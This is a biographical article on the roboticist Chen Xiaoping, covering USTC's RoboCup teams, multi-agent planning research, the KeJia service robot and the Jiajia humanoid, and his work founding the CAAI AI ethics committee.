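# Chen Xiaoping: from service robots at USTC to writing on AI ethics

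## Education, university posts and RoboCup leadership

Chen Xiaoping (陈小平) is a computer scientist and roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, Anhui province. Chen directed the university's Robotics Laboratory, led its team in the international robot competition RoboCup, and headed the work on the service robot KeJia and the humanoid Jiajia. In 2018 Chen took on the task of setting up an AI ethics committee for the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national learned society for the field, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019). Chen's views on ethics are of interest because Chen came to the job of drafting guidelines with long experience of how machines behave in conditions their programmers did not expect. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯 [Hou], 2022), a Japanese-language survey of Chinese research on AI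 ethics between 2017 and 2021, gave Chen particular attention.

### University career

Little is public about Chen's education. *陳小平*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, gives 1955 as Chen's year of birth and lists the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and Anhui University as places of study, without degrees, subjects or dates. USTC's official 2020 profile, *陈小平*, does not cover Chen's education.

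That profile describes Chen as a professor in the school of computer science, working on formal models of intelligent agents and techniques for multi-robot systems. It does not say when the professorship began. China Daily (2014) reported that Chen's group had one professor, four assistant professors and about 30 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. In July 2015 the university's robotics centre held the first meeting of an academic committee chaired by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University. Its members included Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who, like Veloso, was prominent in RoboCup research.

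Xinhua in June 2019 and the Berggruen Institute's *Xiaoping Chen*, a profile written for a 2021–2022 fellowship, both call Chen director of the Robotics Laboratory. The Berggruen and university profiles also list two posts outside the laboratory: director of a "Robot Technical Standard Innovation Base" and executive member of the Global AI Council. The profiles are several years old, so it is uncertain whether Chen still holds any of these posts in 2026.

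Chen has continued to publish. The USTC Robotics Lab's list of its 2025 papers, *2025年论文发表*, opens with an article Chen wrote alone on three principles for artificial intelligence. Two engineering papers with colleagues follow, one on a robotic hand that combines rigid and soft parts and can carry heavy loads, the other on a robot that picks long fruits and vegetables. Chen also advises WrightEagle.AI, the successor to the competition team Chen once supervised.

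### RoboCup and the WrightEagle record

RoboCup is a yearly robot competition with a research conference. Its long-term goal is to build a team of robots that can beat the human World Cup winners at football by 2050. The 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea, had 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, according to Tsinghua University (2026), whose team won the football league for large humanoids.

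RoboCup's leagues test different abilities. In the 2D Simulation League, two teams of eleven programs play football on a virtual pitch, so the result depends on decisions and teamwork. In the Standard Platform League, every team programs the same model of robot. Mechanical design also matters in the leagues for small humanoids and for small and medium-sized machines. RoboCup@Home replaces football with tasks in a realistic, non-standardised home, where robots must find their way, recognise objects in natural light, handle them and deal with people.

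USTC's Multi-Agent Systems Laboratory founded the university's RoboCup team, WrightEagle, in 1998. The website of WrightEagle's 2D branch dates the team's first RoboCup season to 1999, but the university says the team entered in 2000 and calls it the first from China. After the 2015 competition, the university's *WrightEagle Team Won in the 19th RoboCup* (2015) credited the team with 12 world titles and 12 second places. Later profiles of Chen also give 12 titles, but none breaks the figure down by league.

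Six of the twelve titles come from the 2D Simulation League. *WrightEagle 2D Soccer Simulation Team Description 2013* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) lists three titles and five second places over the preceding eight years. The three include the 2011 title, which Bai, Chen and colleagues (2011) described in *WrightEagle and UT Austin Villa*, written jointly with the winners of that year's 3D league. The team won again in 2013, 2014 and 2015, beating the Japanese team HELIOS 2:0 in the 2013 final and 4:0 in the 2015 final. WrightEagle therefore finished first or second in eleven successive tournaments. This record is a better measure of its strength than the number of titles, because luck can decide a single final but cannot explain eleven such finishes in a row. Chen told China Daily (2014) that this league had the fiercest competition, since every other team treated WrightEagle as the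 common opponent.

USTC's service robots won two more titles. KeJia won RoboCup@Home in 2014, as China Daily's *Human-robot technology takes quantum leap* (2014) reported, and a low-cost mobile platform from the same project won a precision test in 2015. The 2015 title deserves somewhat less weight because USTC was a host of that year's competition and had introduced the test with Carnegie Mellon, the National University of Singapore and others. It was also the first time the test was run. The rules capped the cost of the platform's control and sensing systems at 15,000 yuan. USTC's entry could carry 40 kilograms and climb a three-centimetre threshold, and it finished 20 points ahead of the runner-up.

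That makes eight of the twelve, and the university's accounts do not clearly give the leagues and years of the other four. Its profile refers to twelve "world championships/first places", which suggests that the total includes wins in single events as well as overall league titles. The university's running counts are also unclear. The University of Science and Technology of China's *USTC Robots Stand on the Podium in RoboCup 2013* (2014) calls the 2013 victory the team's fifth title and in the same paragraph credits USTC with four gold medals in nine years. The second figure agrees with the team's own count for the 2D league.

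### What simulated football demands

The organisers of RoboCup 2013 describe a simulated football match in which each of the 22 players is a separate program. A central server holds the true positions of the ball and every player. Each program receives only a partial and noisy picture through simulated sight, hearing and body sense, and has to choose a basic command, such as dash, turn or kick, within a short decision cycle.

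Suppose an attacker runs at goal against two defenders. The nearer defender should challenge for the ball while the other covers the goal, but each independently misjudges who is nearer 20 per cent of the time. If only one of them is wrong, either both challenge and leave the goal open, or both hang back and allow a free shot. The chance of this is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. If both are wrong, they swap roles, but one still challenges and the other still covers the goal. The defenders therefore mainly need to agree, and judging distance more accurately is only one way to do that. They could also agree by communicating, but messages between players are limited.

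The standard mathematical description of this kind of problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of agents and a set of possible states of the world;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions;
- the probability of each observation, given what has happened;
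- one reward, which all the agents share.

Each agent must choose its actions from its own history of observations, without seeing the other agents' histories. The problem is hard because there are so many possible histories. If an agent can receive any of five observations at each step, ten steps produce 5¹⁰ possible histories, nearly ten million. A complete plan must include an action for each and fit the teammates' plans.

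Chen worked on this problem with Feng Wu, then a doctoral student at USTC, and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts. In *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication* (2009), Wu, Zilberstein and Chen had agents plan "online", during the action and only for the situation they had reached, instead of preparing a complete plan in advance. The longer version, *Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication* (2011), describes how the agents stay coordinated: they all generate the same conditional plan, which tells each agent what to do for each thing it might have observed. In the example, both defenders would work out that the left one challenges and the right one covers. This choice will sometimes be second best, but the two cannot collide.

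An agent communicates when it detects an inconsistency between what it has seen and the histories on which the common plan is based, for example because the attacker has already got past the left defender. If the channel is unavailable, the agent can postpone the message. The method also limits the memory used at each step, because otherwise there would soon be too many histories to compute with.

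All this presupposes teammates that run the same algorithm. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2011), in *Online Planning for Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, dropped that condition and asked how an agent should cooperate with strangers, with no agreement beforehand. They treated each moment as a small game and estimated the worth of the moves by simulating many possible continuations. Their search procedure, known as UCT, favours the move with the highest value of

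average result so far + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation, n the number that tried this move, and c a constant. The second term is large for moves that the search has hardly tried, so a promising option does not drop out after one unlucky simulation. The paper includes a proof that the algorithm converges. In the same year Wu completed a thesis under Chen's supervision, *Decision-Theoretic Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011).

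For football, WrightEagle's developers start from a wider model than the DEC-POMDP, the partially observable stochastic game, because it includes opponents with their own aims. They then simplify it drastically, assuming that all teammates and opponents act rationally and having each program plan as if it faced an ordinary Markov decision process, in which one decision-maker knows the current state. The calculation therefore largely leaves out who has seen what, a question central to the papers with Zilberstein.

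Even this simplified problem is far too large to search move by move. Bai, Wu and Chen (2012), in *Towards a Principled Solution to Simulated Robot Soccer*, broke it into a hierarchy of subtasks. Attack, for instance, divides into shooting, dribbling and passing, and only at the bottom of the hierarchy come single kicks and turns. Their method, MAXQ-OP, builds on an existing way of splitting up values called MAXQ:

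Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Here Q is the value of choosing subtask a while pursuing the larger task i in state s. V is the value of the subtask itself, and C is the expected value of the rest of the larger task after the subtask ends. An attacking player can then compare a pass with a dribble by adding V and C for each, using rules of thumb to estimate them when exact calculation would take too long.

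*Disruptive innovations in RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2016), a history of the league, reports that WrightEagle also abandoned "the pursuit of absolute accuracy" and divided the continuous field into discrete areas according to which player could reach them. With fewer positions to compare, a program could look further ahead in the time available.

Planning probably helped WrightEagle win its titles, but the team was already very good. Bai and colleagues began by observing that nobody knew whether principled methods of this kind mattered much to success in the league, and they reported outstanding performances by the agents that used theirs. The team's record partly fits, with three victories in the eight tournaments up to 2012 and then three in the next three. But WrightEagle had been reaching finals since 2005, seven years before the paper, and the planner's effect can't be separated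 from that of ball control, opponent analysis or years of accumulated code using match results alone.

### Organising roles and prizes

Chen competed in RoboCup and also helped to run it. The university and the Berggruen Institute list Chen as chair of the competition and its conference in 2008 and 2015, while Baidu Baike lists Chen as co-chair. USTC co-hosted the 2015 event, which was held in Hefei from 19 to 23 July and drew more than 300 teams and 3,000 participants. Chen was the first-named editor of the proceedings of the 2012 RoboCup symposium in Mexico City, which include Bai and colleagues' paper on their football planner.

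Two longer-term offices are harder to date. Both profiles, from 2020 and 2021–2022, list Chen as chair of the Chinese RoboCup Committee and a trustee of the international RoboCup Federation. Baidu Baike, whose entry uses sources consulted as late as January 2023, lists him as the current chair but a former trustee. That is plausible, because trustees serve fixed terms, and the current trustees on RoboCupJunior's published list have three-year terms. The Chinese committee remains active and was an organiser of an event planned for May 2025 in Beijing, but the announcement by the Huairou District People's Government of Beijing does not name the committee's chair.

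Outside RoboCup, Chen was area chair for robotics at the 2015 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main AI conferences. According to Baidu Baike, Chen was also a member of IJCAI's programme committee in 2007 and a senior member in 2009, did similar work for other AI conferences between 2005 and 2008, and served on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and the *Knowledge Engineering Review*.

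Most of Chen's prizes went to teams, though short biographies tend not to separate these from individual awards. The university's profile classes the twelve RoboCup titles as team awards, along with IJCAI prizes for the best autonomous robot and for general-purpose robot skills, and a first place in a contest for robots that assist the elderly. A best-paper award at ROBIO 2016, a robotics conference, is also unlikely to be Chen's alone, because the only paper from that meeting among the profile's ten selected works has six authors.

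Chen's clearest personal distinction is the USTC president's award for outstanding research, which honours staff members or research teams for major results. The profile gives no year for Chen's award. The university says the prize was founded in 2020, but *董振超李传锋获2013年度杰出研究校长奖* (2014), in the university's newspaper Zhongguo Keda Bao, reports that two physicists won it for 2013. The 2020 date may refer to new funding from the university's education foundation, so it does not help to date Chen's award.

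## How the KeJia robot turned spoken requests into actions

Programmers know in advance every basic command that a simulated football player can use, but a person at home may ask a robot for something nobody programmed it to do, and will usually leave out details that another person would take for granted. Chen's group built the service robot KeJia to handle such requests. The University of Science and Technology of China names "open knowledge" as one of the two foundations of Chen's approach. This is knowledge that people have already written down, such as household instructions and dictionaries, which a robot can consult when it lacks the knowledge it needs.

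In *Understanding User Instructions by Utilizing Open Knowledge for Service Robots* (2016), Lu, Wu and Chen used a KeJia robot with a two-wheeled base, a laser range finder, an ordinary camera and a Kinect depth camera. A lift raised its upper body, and its single arm could reach just over 83 centimetres and hold about 500 grams. The battery lasted at least an hour.

### From a sentence to a task

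KeJia first turns speech into text, and a parser then marks the grammatical relations between the words. In "take food out of refrigerator", for example, "food" is the direct object of "take". Grammar does not settle what the verb means, since "take" can mean removing something or bringing it to someone. The program therefore matches the verb to a "frame", a type of event in the digital dictionary FrameNet. It chooses the frame f with the highest value of

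Σ p(f, l | v, x),

where x is the sentence, v its verb, and the sum runs over the verbs l that FrameNet's annotators have listed under f. The program learns these probabilities from about 70,000 annotated examples.

Each frame has roles to fill. Taking, for instance, involves an object and a place to take it from. Suppose the instructions are "go to fridge", "open the fridge door", "take the beer". The last step does not include a place, so the program searches the earlier steps for the most recently mentioned thing that could fill the role. The fridge door was mentioned most recently, but a door cannot contain or support a beer, so the program chooses the fridge.

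On sentences from a collection of household knowledge, the program filled roles correctly in 78 per cent of the cases it answered but only 54 per cent of all cases, so many requests failed before planning began.

### Finding the missing steps

That collection is Open Mind Indoor Common Sense (OMICS), gathered from internet users for indoor robots. Lu and colleagues used two of its 48 tables. One breaks tasks into steps, and the other matches a person's wishes or complaints with things that might help.

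OMICS contributors explained how to serve a drink, but not how to "take" or "put" something, because people already know how. Lu and colleagues supplied some of the missing definitions by rewriting 43 FrameNet frames in a formal language. Their version, Re-FrameNet, defines a verb by what must be true before, during and after the action.

Take the request "clean up toys", with one toy and a toy box on the floor. KeJia has no action called "clean up", so the program proceeds as follows:

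1. It finds the task in OMICS, which gives two steps: "pick up toys from floor" and "put toys in toybox".
2. It compares each step with the robot's six basic actions: move, find, pick up, put down, open and close. Picking up is among them.
3. "Put" is not, so the program looks up its definition in Re-FrameNet and searches for basic actions that would satisfy it. It finds two: move to the toy box, then put down the toy.
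4. It passes the complete plan to the software that controls the wheels and arm.

If the planner can't handle a step, the program searches OMICS for another task with the same meaning and tries the steps listed there. It keeps a record of the tasks it has already tried so that it can't get stuck in a loop.

The search in the third step uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the programmer states rules and a solver looks for a set of facts that breaks none of them. A rule for putting toys away would read roughly

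← process(put, t, t′), not true(in(toy, toybox), t′).

Because its left-hand side is empty, this rule prohibits any plan that begins the task at time t and ends it at t′ with the toy outside the box. The basic actions also have conditions. KeJia can pick up a toy only if it is near the toy and has a belief about where the toy is.

"I have a headache" is harder in one respect, because the speaker has not asked for any action. The program looks up the complaint in the OMICS table of helpful tasks, which includes "with pain medication" and "give them an aspirin". The planner could not use "with pain medication", but it found a plan for giving the person an aspirin, and KeJia carried it out. The algorithm accepts the first suggestion for which it finds a plan. It does not compare the suggestions or check whether aspirin is safe for that person.

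### How often the method produced a plan

Lu and colleagues ran the program on 11,885 tasks and 467 desires from OMICS, adding one source of knowledge at a time. The first two rows of the table are baselines.

| Knowledge available | Tasks with a plan | Desires with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| OMICS and six basic actions | 157 (1.3%) | 254 (54.4%) |
| Synonyms from FrameNet added | 174 (1.5%) | 261 (55.9%) |
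| Verb definitions from Re-FrameNet added | 756 (6.4%) | 358 (76.7%) |
| Missing roles recovered from context | 935 (7.9%) | 379 (81.2%) |

These figures count all plans, correct or not, and no robot carried them out. Lu and colleagues checked 100 of the 935 task plans by hand and found 64 correct, which suggests about 600 correct plans, or 5 per cent of all the tasks. The new knowledge raised the number of plans more than fivefold. The number of correct plans grew by a factor of about 3.5 if every plan in the second row was correct, and by more if some were wrong.

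The 81 per cent for desires looks much better, but Lu and colleagues report no similar check of those plans. Desires are also easier to plan for, because the program needs a plan for only one of several ways to help.

About two-thirds of the recorded task failures occurred because the program could not match the request to a frame or Re-FrameNet did not define the frame. Large language models now do much of this work, because a model trained on vast amounts of text can usually list the steps of an ordinary household task without a hand-built table. Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images and a written or spoken request directly into movements.

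### Acting on assumptions

OMICS can supply the steps for serving a drink, but not the location of the drinks in a particular house. Cui, Shuai and Chen (2020) dealt with this in *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* by letting the robot plan with objects it had not yet seen. If someone asks for two apples and the robot knows of one, the program adds a second apple to its description of the house, with an assumed location. The plan includes an action to look for it. If the robot sees the apple, the assumption becomes a belief. If not, the program assumes another location, and it may try each place only once per task.

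While the robot works, a monitor checks new observations against the conditions for the current action and all later ones. The robot can change its plan as soon as it learns that a later step will fail, or when it comes across something useful.

Cui and colleagues tested the system on a model of KeJia in a simulated house, with a user called Jamie. In one trial, the robot went to fetch a coke from the cupboard, where it had recorded one, but the coke was gone. The program deleted the record and assumed there was coke on the kitchen table, which was also wrong. It then correctly assumed there was coke on the dining table, and the robot brought Jamie one from there. In another trial, Jamie sent the robot to the wrong table for a cup. The robot found nothing there, so it went to the kitchen table, where it had seen a cup during an earlier task.

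The robot can also take advantage of objects it didn't expect to find. When Jamie wanted a coke and a beer, it found a beer beside the coke and dropped its plan to fetch one from the cupboard.

In the trial with a bowl, the robot found the bowl where it expected, failed twice to pick it up, and went back to Jamie to report the failure. This was sensible because the user at least learned what had happened, but the planner had no other way to get the bowl. Cui and colleagues describe one run of each of five scenarios and give no success rate, so the trials show that the logic works, but not how often it would work on a physical robot.

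### The Rong-Cha principle and soft arms

The second foundation of Chen's approach, the Rong-Cha principle (融差性), seems to address errors that better planning does little to fix, such as a hand closing in slightly the wrong place. Neither the university's profile of Chen nor the Berggruen Institute's defines the principle. Its name combines a character for melting or blending (融) with one for difference or discrepancy (差), and it most likely means that a robot should absorb mismatches between its model and the world rather than depend on a perfect model. KeJia's revisable assumptions fit that reading, and the laboratory's soft arms fit it even better because they absorb errors physically.

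Chen explained the reasoning behind the arms in Cyprus Mail's *Robot arm for delicate tasks made in China* (2021). A home is a "non-closed" environment, with too many unknowns for a robot to model. (Closedness is also central to Chen's theory of where AI is safe to use.) A rigid arm reaching for a microwave could cause a disaster if a cat came close. A soft arm needs less precise models and perception, and Chen said it could open a drawer even while someone interfered.

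A soft arm helps when opening a drawer because the sideways force on the handle is roughly the arm's stiffness multiplied by its error in position. If the arm is 5 millimetres off the drawer's line of travel and has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it pushes sideways with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object, and the drawer may jam. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the arm bends and the force is only 1 newton.

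Soft arms tend to be weak. In *Design, Control, and Applications of a Soft Robotic Arm* (2020), Jiang, Wang and colleagues traced much of this weakness to buckling, in which a loaded structure suddenly bends or twists out of shape, and argued that earlier designers had often neglected twisting. Their arm consists of air chambers inside a honeycomb skeleton. As Soft Robotics Toolkit's *HPN Manipulator* explains, a honeycomb resists compression and shear while adding little weight. Inflating different chambers bends the arm in different directions. One prototype held a sideways load of 3 kilograms, six times the limit of KeJia's rigid arm in 2016.

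Softness also makes an arm harder to control, since the same air pressure produces different shapes depending on the weight the arm holds. Jiang and colleagues therefore built three controllers. One relies on an accurate model and does not check the result. Another uses a rough estimate of how pressure changes move the tip, and corrects itself as it goes. The third learns by trial and error without a model, though the team demonstrated it only for movement in a plane.

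Self-correction can make up for a poor model, even if the model never improves. Suppose the tip must move 10 centimetres, and the model predicts 1 centimetre per unit of pressure when the true figure is 0.7. Ten units leave the tip 3 centimetres short. The controller measures the gap and adds three units, which leaves 0.9 centimetres, and the next correction leaves 0.27. After n steps, the remaining error is 10 × 0.3ⁿ centimetres.

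Science and Technology Daily's *First Interactive Soft Robot Commits Daily Tasks* (2021) listed opening doors, drawers and bottles and cleaning glasses among the tasks for the laboratory's soft robot. The headline's claim of a "first" depends heavily on the word "interactive", because other groups had already built soft arms. Jiang and colleagues cite one by the company Festo that also carried 3 kilograms. Cost was another obstacle, since a 60-centimetre arm cost about 3,500 yuan to print but the industrial air-control system that drove it cost about 30,000.

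In more recent research, robots tolerate contact and also use it to gather information. *Learning to infer and manipulate through distributed whole-arm interaction* (2026) describes a part-rigid, part-soft arm that grasps objects without vision. Motion sensors inside the soft structure measure its movement, and a learned control policy infers the information it needs about the object from the history of contact.

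### Competitions, a shopping mall and ordinary homes

KeJia's best competition result was winning RoboCup@Home in 2014. It came second in 2013 and 2015. In the 2014 benchmark tests before the final, the team scored 9,305 points, against 5,701 for the runner-up from Eindhoven. It also had the highest benchmark total in 2013 and 2015. KeJia may also have won the two IJCAI prizes, but neither profile of Chen gives the year or names the robot.

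The RoboCup result is weaker evidence for the language system than it may appear. In the test closest to Lu and colleagues' work, referees give the robot randomly generated requests in ordinary language. KeJia came third in that test in 2013, with half the winner's score, first in 2014, by 750 points to 700, and second in 2015. Even in 2014, the test gave KeJia only about 8 per cent of its benchmark points. It would have led comfortably without them, so the overall victory owed more to its other abilities.

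Points also rank teams without measuring how often a robot fails, and small failure rates add up quickly in household tasks. Suppose a robot performs each basic action correctly 95 per cent of the time and cannot retry. Putting away one toy takes four actions, so the robot succeeds 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). Putting away ten toys takes forty actions, and the chance of getting them all right is 13 per cent. A competition run or a filmed case study can show that a robot can do a task, but a family would need to know how it performs over months, in rooms its makers have never seen.

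The group's longest public trial took place in the largest shopping mall in the provincial capital. It lasted about 40 days from December 2014, including ten days of debugging, according to *KeJia Robot* (Yingfeng Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2015). The robot guided customers to shops, covering more than 7.5 kilometres in about 150 tours. *Robots Serve Humans in Public Places*, a later paper by Yingfeng Chen, Wu and colleagues, puts the number of customers served at about 530. It gives the mall's size as 30,000 square metres, whereas the earlier paper gives the robot's floor as more than 10,000. The smaller figure better describes where the robot worked, because the robot's map measured 205 by 68 metres, or just under 14,000 square metres.

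In the mall, KeJia ran into problems that might not have appeared in a small test area. Laser range finders detect glass only from certain angles, so the team marked glass walls on the map by hand and had the robot give them less weight when estimating its position. Crowds were also a problem, because a robot that plans a new route whenever people block its way can go back and forth between two busy passages without getting anywhere. The team therefore had KeJia look for a way around nearby, then ask people to move, and plan a completely new route only if both failed.

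The robot's service in the mall ran without trouble only 75 per cent of the time. The most common failure was the robot losing track of its position. Customers seemed more interested in chatting with it through a phone app, and deliberately said things it could not handle in the hope of a funny reply. The mall version's arms could only gesture, so the trial did not test grasping, which a household robot would have to do many times a day.

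## Jiajia and the move into AI ethics

While customers in the shopping mall were chatting with KeJia for fun, Chen's group was already building Jiajia (佳佳), a humanoid robot with conversation as one of its main functions. Jiajia has long hair, traditional Chinese dress and a woman's face made of silicone. The group spent three years developing it with Chinese partners, and the university unveiled it in Hefei on 15 April 2016, as Xinhua's *New interactive 'robot goddess' unveiled in east China* (2016) reported.

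### What Jiajia could do

The University of Science and Technology of China said that Jiajia had a "preliminary" ability to follow dialogue, combine small facial expressions with lip and body movements, find its way through large, changing spaces, and use cloud services. At the launch, Chen said that the next step was to make the robot laugh and cry, according to a report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website (2016).

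Most of Jiajia's new features were in its face. Chen explained in China Daily's *Realism Puts Humanoid in Class of Its Own* (2016) that most Chinese companies worked only on voice recognition, whereas Jiajia matched its movements to its speech. It smiled when it said "I am happy", but this didn't require anything in the robot that corresponded to happiness.

It is less clear whether Jiajia could read other people's faces. Global Times' *Professor instills "Chinese virtues" in service robot*, published the month Jiajia launched, reported that it could recognise a user's expression and respond. Two months later, Chen told China Daily that this ability was the next step. Chen's own statement is better evidence, so Jiajia probably couldn't do this in spring 2016.

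In January 2017, Chen showed Jiajia at an economic conference in Shanghai. According to AFP's *Chinese humanoid robot turns on the charm in Shanghai* (2017), the robot correctly answered a question about the day's weather, held basic conversations and recognised whether a questioner was a man or a woman, but it often could not answer simple questions. Chen also played a video of a less lifelike robot making and serving tea in the laboratory.

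Chen expected robots like Jiajia to take on menial work in restaurants, hospitals, nursing homes and households within five to ten years. Chen argued that young people were turning away from jobs such as waitressing and that the population was ageing. Chen told China Daily that people in their sixties were looking after most of the 80-year-olds who travelled to southern China for their health, because there were too few young people to do it. Jiajia was not for sale, and in CRIEnglish's *China's first advanced AI interactive robot shows up in Shanghai* (2017), Chen called it too immature to be a product but expected its technology to appear in one within two or three years.

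### The "robot goddess" and its critics

The Chinese press soon called Jiajia the "robot goddess". *Lifelike product Jiajia that could redefine robots* (Ma and Gao, 2016) described a young executive who seemed bewitched by Jiajia at a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin. Jiajia replied that it had no boyfriend because it was devoted to its work. The executive quickly realised from the tone of voice that the speaker was a robot.

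Some foreign outlets criticized what the team had programmed Jiajia to say. At the launch, it warned photographers that coming too close would make its face look fat. When Chen greeted it, it answered, "Yes my lord, what can I do for you?", according to a Daily Mail article that USTC reposted on its news site. The university also reposted Gizmodo's *China's First Ultra Realistic Robot Is Also Ultra Bad for Women* (2016), which objected that the robot made women seem "submissive and image-obsessed". Gizmodo did not treat the problem as uniquely Asian, noting that American companies had their own history of creating digital women. Digital Trends' *Chinese scientists built a ‘robot goddess,’ then made it subservient and insecure* likewise called many of the scripted exchanges highly stereotypical.

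These critics were judging a few lines from a launch event. But someone had written those lines into the script, so they are better evidence of the designers' choices than an odd remark would be from a program that composes its own replies.

In July 2012, Chen's team advertised on the university's online forum and asked users to choose five female students as models for Jiajia's face. The team scanned the students' faces in three dimensions, but its members disagreed about which one to use as the standard. Chen told Global Times that the team decided the robot's appearance should suit its function and reflect three Chinese virtues: kindness, diligence and wisdom.

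That may explain the choice among the five faces, but not why the robot called Chen "my lord" or why all five faces belonged to women. The advertisement had settled the latter before the team discussed virtues. The earlier robot's name may offer a clue. Chen took the idea for KeJia from a fairy tale about a fisherman who comes home every day to a tidy house. He discovers that a conch he once saved has turned into a fairy and has been doing the housework. A female servant was therefore part of the project's imagery from 2008, though Chen did not give this as a reason for Jiajia's looks.

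### Neither human nor thing

Chen later drew a more general lesson from people's encounters with Jiajia, which appeared in "AI与情感" ("AI and emotion"), a July 2020 article by Hu Minqi in the newspaper China Science Daily (中国科学报). According to 侯's summary of the article, participants in experiments with Jiajia did not mistake it for a person, but clearly felt that it was not a thing either. Chen called this a new kind of human experience and suggested that a third kind of entity, "not human, not thing" (非人，非物), might be emerging.

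Hou's summary does not give the number of participants, what they did with the robot or how the researchers asked about their impressions. If the researchers offered "neither" as an answer, people might have chosen it for a talking doll as well. To show that Jiajia's face or conversation produced the feeling, the team would have needed to compare Jiajia with a plainer robot. Without more detail, the finding is best treated as an observation by the robot's maker.

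Chen's suggestion of a third kind of entity also goes further than the observation. People's feeling that Jiajia fits neither category reflects how they classify things, but it does not show what Jiajia is. The feeling could still matter in practice, because how people experience a robot may affect whether they confide in it or rely on it.

In September 2020, Chen took up that practical side in the journal *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究). Chen wrote that some of the public might soon accept robots that interact emotionally, because people usually do not care whether the emotion a robot displays is real human emotion, though scientists and philosophers had assumed they would. Chen thought that experts could hardly endorse this indifference, but that society would have to decide whether to accept the people who felt this way or correct them.

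The two articles are compatible if people can know that a robot's emotion is not human and not mind the difference. Correcting such people would be difficult, because a label such as "this robot has no feelings" would add nothing to what they already know. Society would have to persuade them that the difference matters, or restrict what designers may build.

Elderly care, one of the uses Chen had in mind for Jiajia, shows why the choice is hard. An old person who enjoys a robot's company and knows it is a robot has not been deceived, and calling the pleasure a mistake would be patronising. But a robot that smiles because its sentence contains the word "happy" may not detect that the person is getting worse, and relatives may visit less if the robot seems to be good company.

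Other Chinese writers in 侯's survey would probably answer Chen's question differently. Dai Yibin (戴益斌) argued in 2020 that robots cannot be moral agents, because they have no mental states, but might become moral patients, meaning beings to which others can owe moral consideration. A robot might qualify if it had mastered language and actively engaged with people, as a care robot might, or if people had formed a meaningful relationship with it. On Dai's view, people's attachment to a robot could help give it moral standing, so there would be less reason to correct that attachment. Fu Changzhen (付长珍) held in 2019 that a robot's emotions are probably only reactions to situations. On Fu's view, the difference people ignore is the important one, because robots lack the empathy on which human responsibility rests.

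### The CAAI ethics committee

When these articles appeared, Chen had been at work on the ethics committee of the AI association CAAI for about two years. Accounts of when the committee began differ, apparently because they date different steps:

- In 2018, the association appointed Chen to set up the committee, which held its first conference that year, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*.
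- On 26 May 2019, the association founded the committee, according to 侯.
- On 11 December 2019, an article on Chen's views still gave Chen's title as director of a committee "in preparation" (筹).

Most likely, a working group existed from 2018, the association launched it publicly in May 2019, and formal approval was still pending in December. In January 2019, the committee was already planning to meet again in May. At a conference in Nanjing that May, the association's director, Li Deyi, said he had great expectations for the committee.

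The committee planned to study particular industries before writing any rules. Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019) listed data services, medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and elderly care robots. Chen told the South China Morning Post that elderly care was especially urgent. The committee planned to publish its research and then submit draft guidelines to policymakers. Its discussions included sociologists and legal experts as well as people from AI research and industry.

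Chen told Xinhua in June 2019 that the guidelines would have three levels. The top level was the basic mission of AI, which would stay the same for a long time. Ethical rules would follow from the mission, and compulsory codes of practice, such as technical norms, product standards and industry regulations, would apply the rules to particular uses. For a robot in a nursing home, the mission might be to improve the residents' lives, a rule might protect their privacy, and a product standard might specify when the robot's camera must be off.

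A manufacturer could be caught breaking only the lowest level, so much depended on whether the committee got that far. Chen seems to have recognised this, and wanted a complete system of AI ethics, including mechanisms for putting the guidelines into effect. Chen also said it was not enough to restrict what companies could deploy, and that the mission should be to maximise benefits, especially by solving major social problems.

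Chen said the plan had the backing of AI research leaders at organisations including Microsoft, the China Robot Industry Alliance, the Berggruen research centre at Peking University and the news app Jinri Toutiao. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, said that he and Wendell Wallach of Yale wanted the United States and Europe to cooperate more with China on AI ethics.

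There is no clear sign that the committee published the guidelines. In 2022, 侯 could not confirm any concrete results from the committee but expected it to become an important centre for research. Other bodies moved faster. On 17 June 2019, five days after Chen's interview, a national expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "agile" governance. Tencent published a report on the ethics of technology in July, and a group of young scientists issued a declaration in Shanghai in August. Another list of general principles would have added little by then, but compulsory codes for care robots or medical AI could still have been useful.

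Chen's ideas about how to organise the work also changed. In the December 2019 article, Chen proposed separate departments for technical research that complied with ethical rules and for writing and improving those rules. The September 2020 paper no longer mentioned this division and gave more attention to the kind of innovation AI should serve, a subject central to Chen's later theory.

Teaching produced more visible results. The University of Science and Technology of China set up an online training course in AI ethics, with *人工智能伦理导引* ("An Introduction to AI Ethics") as its recommended textbook. The reading list omits the editor's name, so it does not show whether Chen edited the book. But Chen's influence on the course is clear, because the list of recommended papers opens with an interview with Chen and two of Chen's articles.

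The rest of the list combines social questions with engineering. One of the three recommended books is about population ageing, the problem Chen had hoped Jiajia would help with. Several papers, one co-written by Van den Hoven, deal with value-sensitive design, in which designers ask early whom a product will affect and what those people care about. The method might have helped with Jiajia, since asking a range of women about the script before the launch would probably have revealed the objections the press later raised. Other papers explain how to train neural networks for several goals at once, such as accuracy and fairness.

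It is uncertain who leads the committee in 2026. 侯 still described Chen as its director in 2022.

### Why Chen turned to ethics

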